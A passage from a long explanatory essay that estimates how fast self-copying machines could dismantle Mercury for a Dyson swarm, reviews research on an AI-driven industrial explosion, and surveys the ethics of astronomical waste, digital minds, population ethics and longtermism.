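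If every square kilometre yields another 670 in each five-year cycle, six cycles give 670⁶, or about 9 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. The whole sphere is 4.2 × 10¹⁶, so the job takes slightly less than six cycles, or 29 years. This estimate is crude because it treats each cycle's output as arriving all at once. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet being dismantled in the last four years.

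The crude loop makes it possible to vary the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the assumptions | Years to use up Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Start with one square metre of panels | 40 |
| A tenth of the material is usable, not half | 37 |
| Nine out of ten new collectors fail at once | 43 |
| 1% of the power lifts material, not 10% | 45 |
| One year to make and place collectors | 8 |
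| Ten years | 53 |
| Twenty years | 97 |

Most of these changes barely matter. Starting with a millionth of the panels adds only eleven years because the loop multiplies so quickly. (Where less material is usable or most collectors fail, the finished swarm is also smaller.) Later breakdowns matter even less. On these assumptions, a collector does enough work to replace itself in under three days, so the swarm would still grow even if collectors wore out within a year.

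The time lag matters far more, since doubling it nearly doubles the total. In those five years, the collectors must be made, and so must the mines, refineries and launchers for the next cycle, which will need 670 times as many of them as the one before. Armstrong and Sandberg leave these machines out of the calculation and say the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop is possible. That is true, but nearly all the difficulty lies in making the loop possible.

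For example, suppose the machines on Mercury can make 99% of what they need by weight, and the other 1% has to come from Earth. The collectors from the second cycle alone would weigh about 1.8 billion tonnes, so Earth would have to send 18 million tonnes, far more than all the rockets in history have launched. The loop would stall within about ten years. People couldn't steer the machines from Earth either, because a radio signal takes four to twelve minutes to reach Mercury, and the reply takes just as long.

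### The last few per cent

Engineers use the term *closure* for the share of its own needs that such a system can meet. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, examined closure for a factory on the Moon. A "seed" of 100 tons would land, dig up lunar soil, and build copies of itself along with whatever else people wanted. The designers hoped it would produce one copy a year.

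*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* illustrates how much time self-copying factories could save with a plan to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years. If the plant and its copies each made one copy a year, there would be about 4,000 plants after twelve years, and they could finish the job in another eighteen months.

NASA's team calculated that a lunar factory could supply more than 90% of its own materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of useful material. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram if the factory were designed around only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used the 84 elements that American industry does. The team suggested that it might be more economical to stop at 90–95% and send the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

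A single factory on the Moon could rely on "vitamins", parts shipped from Earth, but the Mercury loop could not do so for long. The team also admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that they chose 100 tons partly because it seemed a believable load for NASA to launch, which doesn't show that 100 tons of machinery would be enough.

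Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose getting round this by starting with less than a complete self-copying factory. The first shipment is 7.7 tonnes of machines, including excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which operators on Earth would control. These machines can make only crude equipment from poor alloys, so the second generation is two and a half times as heavy for the same work. Later generations improve, until the fifth makes its own computer chips and the sixth makes everything.

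In their model, this takes about twenty years. Landing 12 tonnes on the Moon produces 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, while landing 41 tonnes and running the machines at full capacity produces up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. They say the industry could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States within another few decades.

The model has three main bottlenecks:

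- **Chips.** If Earth has to keep supplying the chips, the weight it must launch grows exponentially along with the industry.
- **Printing speed.** Commercial 3D printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour. At that rate each generation could take ten years instead of two, so the plan needs faster printers or other methods, such as casting.
- **Sunlight.** Machines that have power 40% of the time, not 70%, end up with less than a tenth of the growth.

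Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and they don't price the technology or the operators. But their numbers can be used to add the missing machinery to the Mercury loop. One of their 7.7-tonne sets of machinery makes four kilograms of parts an hour. To keep up with the first square kilometre of panels, Mercury would need about 15,000 sets weighing 116,000 tonnes, thirty times as much as the panels. Each cycle would then multiply the whole system by 22 instead of 670, and using up the planet would take 56 years. Starting with only 120 tonnes of equipment, close to the mass of NASA's seed, would add about eleven more years.

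So heavy machinery doesn't stop the loop, and a seed that a large space programme could plausibly send might still complete the work within a lifetime. The seed would have to make all its own parts, in heat and vacuum, without waiting for instructions. No machine on Earth comes close to this, even where parts are easy to get.

### How fast can industry double?

A system that grows 670-fold in five years doubles about every six months. The world economy takes a few decades to double. Researchers studying a possible "industrial explosion" have recently examined whether AI could close that gap. Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

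In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots could earn back their cost so quickly that, if their owners spent the earnings on more robots, the robot population could double in a matter of months. Outside investment might make it grow faster still. They also point to much faster growth in biology, where duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days. If society could build useful robots that copied themselves as fast as fruit flies do, industry as a whole might grow about as fast.

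The comparison has the same weakness as Armstrong and Sandberg's acorn. Duckweed floats in its nutrients and only has to build more duckweed. But engineers can devote a lot of resources now to building something that allows faster copying later, which evolution cannot do.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect the explosion to come in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots copy themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling every week and the natural resources that would limit it.

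The most careful argument for speed, in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, only AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He thinks such an AI could also operate robots, since jobs like mechanical engineering and animation already require a grasp of space and physics. The machinery already exists, and people have used remote controls to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

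Binder then applies von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The method is ordinarily of little use because workers can't be manufactured. If robots do the work, however, they can be produced like any other input, and Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. An economy that consumed half its output, compared with about four-fifths today, and reinvested the rest would still double every twenty months.

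Binder considers the usual objections to such rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, because workers could move to those tasks from all the others. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Governments could ban the robots, but he expects some country would allow them and become vastly richer.

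This table shows how long each rate would take to get from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm, which is about 55 doublings:

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Time to a full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Davidson and MacAskill's fast case | 1 year |
| Six months | The Mercury loop | 29 years |
| One year | Binder, 2017 methods | 55 years |
| Two years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 110 years |
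| 25 years | Roughly today's economy | 1,400 years |

Self-copying industry would therefore shorten a project of more than a thousand years to decades, or perhaps a century. It would also outgrow Earth. If an economy doubled its energy use every year, after thirteen years it would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and its waste heat would be a disaster well before then.

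But Binder's rates describe factories on Earth, which have air, water, roads and every kind of supplier nearby. His tables don't cover Mercury, and they can't show whether an AI that can do office work could also do every other kind of work.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes the opposite view. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it is much harder to make computers see and move like a small child than to make them do things adults find difficult, such as playing good chess. The paper builds this into a model of economic growth. In its numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. AI automates the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92, so self-copying factories would arrive about eighty years after clever machines.

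But the gap depends mostly on how fast computing grows, and the example assumes growth of only about 22% a year. At the tenfold annual growth that Legg and his co-authors estimate for effective compute, AI could do the cognitive task after one year and the physical one after eight. At fourfold growth, the physical task would take thirteen years. Those faster rates come from AI that mostly handles text and code, and better programs may not help robots as much. Even so, anyone who expects a gap of many decades has to explain why computing would grow so slowly, or why robots would need even more computing than the model assumes.

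### Robots, rockets and computers in orbit

The robots are still scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid output was doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would make about 16 million humanoids in 2030, but Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Output of robotic arms, the kind of robot factories rely on, was doubling only every eight years.

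Epoch AI also found that emergencies can speed up growth. In the most comparable cases, wartime mobilisation and the production of drones for Ukraine raised it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would shorten the doubling time for established kinds of robot to ten to sixteen months, about the same as in Binder's automated economy, though with people still running the factories.

The robots' abilities are harder to measure. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Metzger and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2013, used a scale from Moravec, who expected robots to reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. They thought mouse-level robots, which learn from simple rewards and failures, would be enough by the end of their programme on the Moon. Mercury would probably need more capable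 robots, because nobody would be close enough to help when something broke unexpectedly.

Launch costs matter less than one might expect. Small commercial landers have charged around $1 million for each kilogram delivered to the Moon. Even at that price, delivering Metzger and colleagues' 12 to 41 tonnes would cost $12 billion to $41 billion. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the industry and keeping a small crew on the Moon to support it would take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries. These are large sums, but governments could afford them if they believed the machines would work.

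Computing in orbit is the closest current proposal to a swarm. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and Google has planned to test two prototypes in 2027. The main attraction is that a satellite in the right orbit gets almost uninterrupted sunlight for power. Cooling is difficult, however, because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it into space.

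A data centre in space using a billion watts would need about three square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. It would also need at least one square kilometre of room-temperature radiators, shaded from the Sun and giving off heat from both sides. Three such data centres would together have as much useful power as the panels that start the Mercury loop.

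Orbital data centres wouldn't start a Dyson swarm, because rockets would have to bring every chip and panel up from Earth, and the data centres couldn't build more of themselves. They could still fund the development of cheaper rockets and give engineers practice assembling large structures in space, both of which a swarm would need.

### Could it begin in 2030?

In 2026 Hassabis said that AGI would come "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", as *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* reports. Even if he is right and this AGI can run robots as well as Binder expects, the industrial explosion would start slowly. Binder finds that the economy's total production would take several years to double, because the machine tools needed to build robots would be in short supply. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

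Suppose a seed factory leaves for Mercury in 2035, which would be very fast given that nobody has designed one. NASA's *Messenger* probe took more than six years to get into orbit there, because a spacecraft falling towards the Sun has to lose a lot of speed. With a similar journey time, the loop could begin in about 2041. After ten years, on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, it would supply enough energy in under two weeks to launch one of the heavy, slow probes to a nearby star. The first probe could then leave in the early 2050s, and the swarm would be complete in the early 2070s. If each cycle took twenty years instead of five, the swarm would not be ready until nearly 2140.

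Doubling every week would remove most of the wait after the factory arrived, but building and delivering the factory would still take years. A much smaller craft like Starshot's could be launched without a swarm, but it would need a laser array that we are still far from being able to build.

Hassabis's prediction could come true on the loosest reading of "begin", in which AGI arrives around 2030 and people start seriously planning interstellar voyages. But if "we travel to the stars" means that a person or even a probe sets off for one, 2030 is probably at least twenty years too early.

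## How many lives are at stake, and whose?

The first probes may leave decades or centuries later than Hassabis hopes. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that such a delay would be an enormous loss, even though nobody is waiting for the probes at their destination. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and that light could support people who will never live because of the delay.

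### The cost of a second

Bostrom counts only the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, because other civilisations might reach more distant regions first. He puts the number of stars at 10¹³, or ten trillion, and makes two estimates of how many lives each star could support.

The cautious estimate assumes that about ten billion biological people could live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people alive at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about thirty trillion fewer lives. Bostrom gives the figure as "over ten trillion".

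His other estimate assumes digital minds. Bostrom cites an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury for the estimate that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He assumes that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, and that simulating a convincing environment takes little extra computation. The computers around each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and those across the supercluster 10³⁸. Each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

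Bostrom can call this a loss only if he assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. He also assumes that a life matters just as much if many other people already exist, and as much in a million years as now. Neither of these last two assumptions has to hold exactly. If variety is part of what makes the world good, for example, its contribution might stop growing as the population rises, while the other contributions keep growing.

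On these figures, digital minds make the total a million billion times larger. Much of that gap arises because Bostrom's figure of ten billion people is roughly what one Earth might hold, and Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The digital minds use all of that light, which works out at 38 watts each, about twice what a human brain uses.

People in orbiting habitats like O'Neill's could use far more of their star's light than people on planets. The ring-shaped habitat in a 1975 NASA study would house 10,000 people and weigh about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it shielding. At 1,000 tonnes a person, a planet with the mass of Mercury would supply habitats for 3 × 10¹⁷ people. The middle row of this table assumes that every star has that much rock to spare, and enough air and water for the habitats.

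| Who lives around each star | Alive at once, per star | Alive at once, supercluster | Lives lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on planets | 10¹⁰ | 10²³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| People in orbiting habitats | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| Digital minds | 10²⁵ | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Even in the first row, one second of delay prevents about 300 times that many lives.

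Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because a delay loses only the part of the future that passes in the meantime, while extinction loses all of it. If the galaxies stay useful for a billion years and the value builds up evenly, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of avoiding extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years. If the only loss from waiting were Ord's figure of one in five billion reachable galaxies a year, the same increase would be worth a delay of fifty million years.

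Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians to "minimize existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This favours delaying expansion only where delay makes things safer, since a civilisation that waits on one planet remains exposed to whatever could destroy it there. According to a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase for the loss caused by delay, but writers who have since used it to argue for protecting the far future typically mean the larger loss from failed or flawed expansion.

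### Who would go?

Bostrom's lower estimate still depends on people living around ten trillion stars, and nobody has shown that people can live permanently anywhere but Earth. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began researching space settlement as enthusiasts. In *A City on Mars* (2023), they conclude that settling Mars soon would be a mistake, because scientists know too little about keeping people healthy there and almost nothing about having children there. They favor decades of research, followed by a large settlement.

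Radiation is the best-measured problem. The detector on NASA's Curiosity rover recorded about 1.8 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and about 0.64 a day on the surface. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career, so a settler without shielding would pass the limit in under three years. A flight to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed takes forty-two years, and at the rate Curiosity measured in space, travellers would receive almost fifty times the limit. A few metres of rock would block most of this radiation, but settlers on Mars would have to live under it, and a starship would have to carry it.

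Much less is known about gravity. Astronauts in orbit can lose 1% or more of the density of their hip bones each month, and the longest single spaceflight lasted only 437 days. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, which may or may not be enough to keep people healthy. Only the Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon have lived in partial gravity, and none stayed much longer than three days. A rotating habitat could avoid the question by imitating Earth's full gravity.

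Nobody knows whether people can reproduce in space. Mouse sperm stored on the International Space Station for almost six years has produced healthy pups, and mouse embryos have begun to develop there, but no mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth in space. A settlement that can't raise healthy children would always need recruits.

Settlers would also have to recycle their air, water and food almost perfectly. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years. They went hungry, and oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14% before the managers pumped in more from outside, a supply that settlers travelling between stars would not have.

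Enough mass might solve most of these problems, and a civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have the energy to launch a lot of it. Suppose a ship as heavy as NASA's ring carries 10,000 people to another star at a tenth of light speed. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, launching it with the fusion fuel it needs for braking would take about a quarter of a second of the swarm's output. The ship would have to accelerate gently, because people can't bear much more than Earth's gravity for long. At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, it would take five weeks to get up to speed and would cover ten times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. No coilgun could be that long, so lasers or engines would have to push the ship.

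Sending people everywhere is much harder. One such ship for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would take nearly 1,900 years of the swarm's output, compared with five weeks for the 500-tonne replicators. The ships would also need 300,000 times as many passengers as there are people on Earth. So people would have to settle a few stars, multiply and move on. Living passengers could not reach other galaxies. Even at 99% of light speed, when time on board runs seven times slower, the trip to Andromeda would last some 360,000 years for them.

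Machines could instead go first and grow people on arrival, from frozen embryos or stored genetic information. That would require artificial wombs and robots that could raise children without any human adults. It might work one day, but it would be a strange and possibly cruel thing to do to the first children.

An expansion powered by six hours of sunlight would therefore be carried out by machines. Any minds aboard would have to be digital, since a mind stored as data adds almost nothing to a probe's weight.

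### When the settlers are software

Whether digital settlers would add to the total depends first on whether they would be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that a suitably designed AI could be. If they are wrong, the total loses the 10³⁸ lives and includes only the people the machines support, of whom there might be none. On most views of welfare, a galaxy full of unconscious machines would be no better than an empty one. But Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers think a being with goals could matter morally without having any experiences.

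Even strong doubts about whether digital minds would be conscious leave a very large expected total. On a simple expected-value calculation, someone who puts the chance at one in a million should still count 10³² lives, a billion times as many as in Bostrom's estimate for people living on planets. The calculation does not settle whether anyone should act on the result.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that many digital minds, if conscious, could be *super-beneficiaries*, beings that get far more well-being out of the same resources than people can. The idea goes back to the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything.

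If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital lives could also be more pleasant. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Someone designing a mind could make its pleasures as strong as the worst pains. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do and so experience thousands of years in one. This would take proportionally more computing, so it wouldn't increase Bostrom's total.

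Other advantages depend on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what you want, a designer could create minds whose only desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that there be at least fourteen stars. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the theory. But digital minds might also do better than us at friendship, knowledge and achievement, because they needn't get tired or distracted. Shulman and Bostrom argue that on most popular theories of welfare, digital minds could be better off than us in at least one of these ways.

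*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two claims: that a single digital mind might benefit more than a single person, and that digital minds might be more numerous. The ease of copying software, which comes first on their list, supports only the second claim. The distinction matters to anyone who would give priority to one being with a much greater need but not to a crowd of beings with smaller ones.

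Either way, human claims to income and political power are threatened, even on non-utilitarian views. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds have an equal right to a universal basic income and multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a person needs to survive. If each digital mind also had a vote, together they could win every election. People could avoid these outcomes only by claiming privileges over beings of equal moral status, or by restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think such restrictions could be fair, since societies would probably restrict human reproduction too if anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

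They suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by this, and people would still be very rich. Shared among eight billion people, 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each of them about a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses today.

Such a bargain is hard to keep when one side is far more numerous and thinks far faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other ideas, creating a large majority of digital minds who want to keep it. But the two are unsure whether it is acceptable to design minds to agree with their designers, given how people would feel about doing the same to children.

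### Does it wrong anyone never to exist?

Bostrom's totals matter as much as he thinks only if it is good to create happy people. On the *total view* in population ethics, one future is better than another if it contains more well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. On this view, creating a happy person is as good as giving the same amount of happiness to people who already exist, and leaving the galaxy empty is a huge loss.

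Defenders of a *person-affecting* view reply that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, people who never exist can't miss out on life, so nobody is wronged if the galaxy stays empty. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people".

Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that, on the total view, a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. With Bostrom's figures, 10³⁸ digital lives, each worth a billionth of a good human life, would be a million times better than 10²³ good human lives.

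The strict person-affecting view has trouble even with the future of Earth. Nearly any large policy changes who has children with whom, and when. On this view, the people of the 23rd century could have no complaint about our climate policy, because they wouldn't exist under a different one. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict view for this reason. Milder versions give extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else.

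On asymmetric versions, we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Someone who holds such a view would see settling space as mostly a danger, because any miserable lives count against it and the happy ones don't count in its favour. Some philosophers who accept the asymmetry would still want enough happy lives to offset unavoidable suffering.

The total and person-affecting views also disagree about how much speed matters. Bostrom argues that if nobody alive today will ever benefit from space, a person-affecting utilitarian should think extinction is bad because it would take an average of perhaps forty years of life from each of us, a harm he compares with that of poverty and disease. But if technology might defeat ageing in time for some of us to benefit, speed matters because others will die before that happens.

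Around 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose success would give each person then living the same enormous benefit. For someone who cares only about existing people, a year's delay would be worth it if it made catastrophe at least 0.7 percentage points less likely, while on the total view a reduction of one part in a billion would be enough.

This urgency applies much more to medicine than to starships. A person who has stopped ageing and has a generous share of the Sun's output hardly needs a second star. Bostrom is less sure. He admits that Bill Gates doesn't seem much better off than many people with far less money, but he thinks advanced technology might let people turn almost unlimited resources into greater minds and longer lives. Even if he is right, no one could use Andromeda's resources for millions of years, because nothing can travel faster than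 light. The case for settling distant galaxies therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that it's good to create the people who would live there.

### How risk shrinks the numbers

Arguments like Bostrom's support *longtermism*, the view that what we should do now depends mainly on how it affects the far future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument and asks whether anything we do now is likely to make a difference for long enough.

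Tarsney compares two ways of giving away $1 million. Spending it on health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then begins to settle the stars. He assumes that if everyone worked only on preventing extinction for those thousand years, they could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

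In his model, settlers spread out from Earth in all directions at speed s, so the number of stars they have reached grows with the cube of time. Each year there is a chance r of some event that makes the original gift irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or, if it had already died out, another intelligent species might take its place. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. Adding up all future years, as long as the settlers stay within the Milky Way and leaving out the lives on Earth, gives:

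value of the gift ≈ p × v × (4/3)πd × s³ × 6/r⁴

Here d is the number of stars in a cubic light-year, and v is the value of one settled star for one year. Tarsney assumes only 300 million people per star, because most stars are red dwarfs and many have no Earth-like planet.

The exponents in this formula matter most. Doubling the speed makes the gift eight times as valuable, while making disruption ten times rarer makes it 10,000 times as valuable. At a tenth of light speed, preventing extinction beats the health programme only if the disruption rate r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If humanity never left the solar system, r would have to be about 11,000 times lower. Settlement therefore greatly strengthens the argument, but reaching distant galaxies may add little. When r is at the threshold, 99% of the value comes in the first 74,000 years of settlement, by which time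 the settlers have travelled only 7,400 light-years.

David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often forget how many risks humanity must survive to have a long future. He mainly targets a later essay in which Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all. Bostrom reasons that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁸ lives on average. Thorstad replies that this is true only if "risk" means the total risk over all ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to reduce its extinction risk to below two in a million per century, while many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

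If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four when r is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the expected number to 1/r, or five. The gain is one century whatever the value of r. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues more generally that people who think the risk of extinction is high should, other things being equal, put a lower value on reducing it.

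Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ future lives. With a risk of 0.1% a century, the expected number falls to 10²⁸, and with 20% it falls to 4 × 10²⁵. These numbers are still vast only because he generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed would take more than 10,000 centuries. At a risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting that long.

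One of longtermists' two main replies is that we live in a "time of perils" and the risk will fall sharply once we get through it. Settlements around many stars might help, since an asteroid or a supervolcano can destroy only one world. But Tarsney warns that dispersal may give limited protection at best against a hostile superintelligence or a war, and Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported.

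The better reply is that nobody knows what the long-run risk will be. Suppose you think there is a 99% chance that the risk per century will stay at 20% and a 1% chance that it will be one in a million. The expected future is then about 10,000 more centuries, nearly all of them from the 1% case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

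Even if the risk never falls, it may not be as high as pessimists say, according to the same reply. The reply compares the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year with the view of another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, that this is at least ten times too high. Tarsney's threshold lies between Stern's figure and Ng's highest figure. On Stern's figure, the health programme is almost 3,000 times as good as preventing extinction, while on Ng's highest figure, preventing extinction is about three times as good as the health programme.

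Thorstad also doubts that people would fill the space available to them. He supposes that settlers need a thousand years to develop a planet before overcrowding makes them want to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. The frontier then advances at only 0.5% of light speed, and Tarsney's threshold falls almost tenfold, to about 0.15% a century. Thorstad adds that, under these assumptions, the health programme would be 500 times as good as preventing extinction at the old threshold. This seems to be a mistake, because Tarsney's equation gives nearly 5,000.

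Even that slow advance may be too optimistic a forecast for people. Families have become smaller in most rich countries, and Thorstad cites a projection in which women continue to have 1.66 children on average and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. At that rate, each generation is about 83% as large as the last, so even if ageing ended and nobody died, the population would level off at roughly six times the size of the first generation, unless longer lives led people to have more children.

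Neither problem would hold back machines. Probes needn't wait until a planet gets crowded, and Thorstad points out that digital minds programmed to value expansion might be much more likely than people to fill the room they have. He suggests that anyone who values creating huge digital populations may want to work on that, even at the expense of future people, but he leaves readers to judge this conclusion.

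Tarsney addresses the uncertainty by assigning small probabilities to the assumptions that favour preventing extinction. He first assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that disruption will be as rare as once in a million years. Preventing extinction is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. If he also allows a one-in-a-hundred chance of travel at 80% of light speed, and a one-in-a-million chance that swarms will run digital minds in the numbers Bostrom imagined, it is worth 160 billion times as much.

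Tarsney is slightly uneasy about the conclusion, since it may depend on outcomes with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He also notes that doubts about the moral standing of simulated minds may be partly moral doubts, which not everyone thinks we should handle by multiplying odds and stakes. One of the paper's reviewers thought the chance of fast travel and star-sized computers might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At those odds, even 10³⁸ lives would add almost nothing to the expected value, and Tarsney's only reply is that such confidence seems excessive.

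## What would make such a future good, and would people aim for it?

Bostrom's totals count lives, but a life is worth adding only if it is good. Hassabis promises "maximum human flourishing" but doesn't define flourishing. Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well, and they have very different implications for what a civilisation should do with a galaxy.

*Hedonists* think that only experiences matter, so a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Nozick challenged this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining an "experience machine" that could make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. He expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the machine, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

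*Preference-satisfactionists* think a life goes well when you get what you want. This view explains why people would refuse the machine, but it also implies that a mind designed to want only what it already has would have a perfect life. *Objective list* theorists think goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better, even for someone who doesn't care about them. They have to explain what belongs on the list and why.

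These disagreements rarely matter in practice today. MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse point out that health, money and education help people on all three theories. But a civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between them. A hedonist might fill a Dyson swarm's computers with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or projects. An objective list theorist would think this wasted nearly all the potential value. A hedonist might say the same of a galaxy full of scholars and artists, because the energy that supports one of them could have produced far more joy.

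### When machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would have left to do if technology had advanced about as far as it can, AI did what people wanted, and nobody was poor or ill. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, since children, pensioners and the idle rich already manage without it. But much of what people do outside work also has a practical purpose, such as going to the gym to stay fit or studying to learn things. They would have much less reason to do either if a pill kept them fit and a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might even be better than loving parents at soothing their baby.

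Bostrom offers several consolations. Pleasure could be intense and constant, and could come from beauty or understanding. People could do things for their own sake. They could also choose goals that rule out help from machines, such as playing golf, where having a drone drop the ball in the hole wouldn't count. And some tasks need a particular person. For example, a friend who wants you at her wedding wouldn't accept even a flawless robot copy.

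How reassuring this is depends on your theory of well-being. A hedonist needs only the pleasure, but someone who values achievement may feel that golf is a poor substitute for curing cancer, which matters because people are dying of it. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose would become scarcer. That loss seems worth accepting, because the alternative is to preserve problems like cancer so that people can have the satisfaction of solving them.

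The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia* (2021), distinguishes two ways of imagining a very good future. A *concrete* utopia is specific and recognisable, and often looks like a pleasant version of the present. A *sublime* utopia is so much better than our lives that we can barely picture it, which makes it easy to dismiss. Carlsmith thinks life could become profoundly better, and he treats the best moments people already have as glimpses of what that would be like. If he is right, a detailed picture of utopia will probably leave out most of what would be good about it.

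### A pleasant world that falls short

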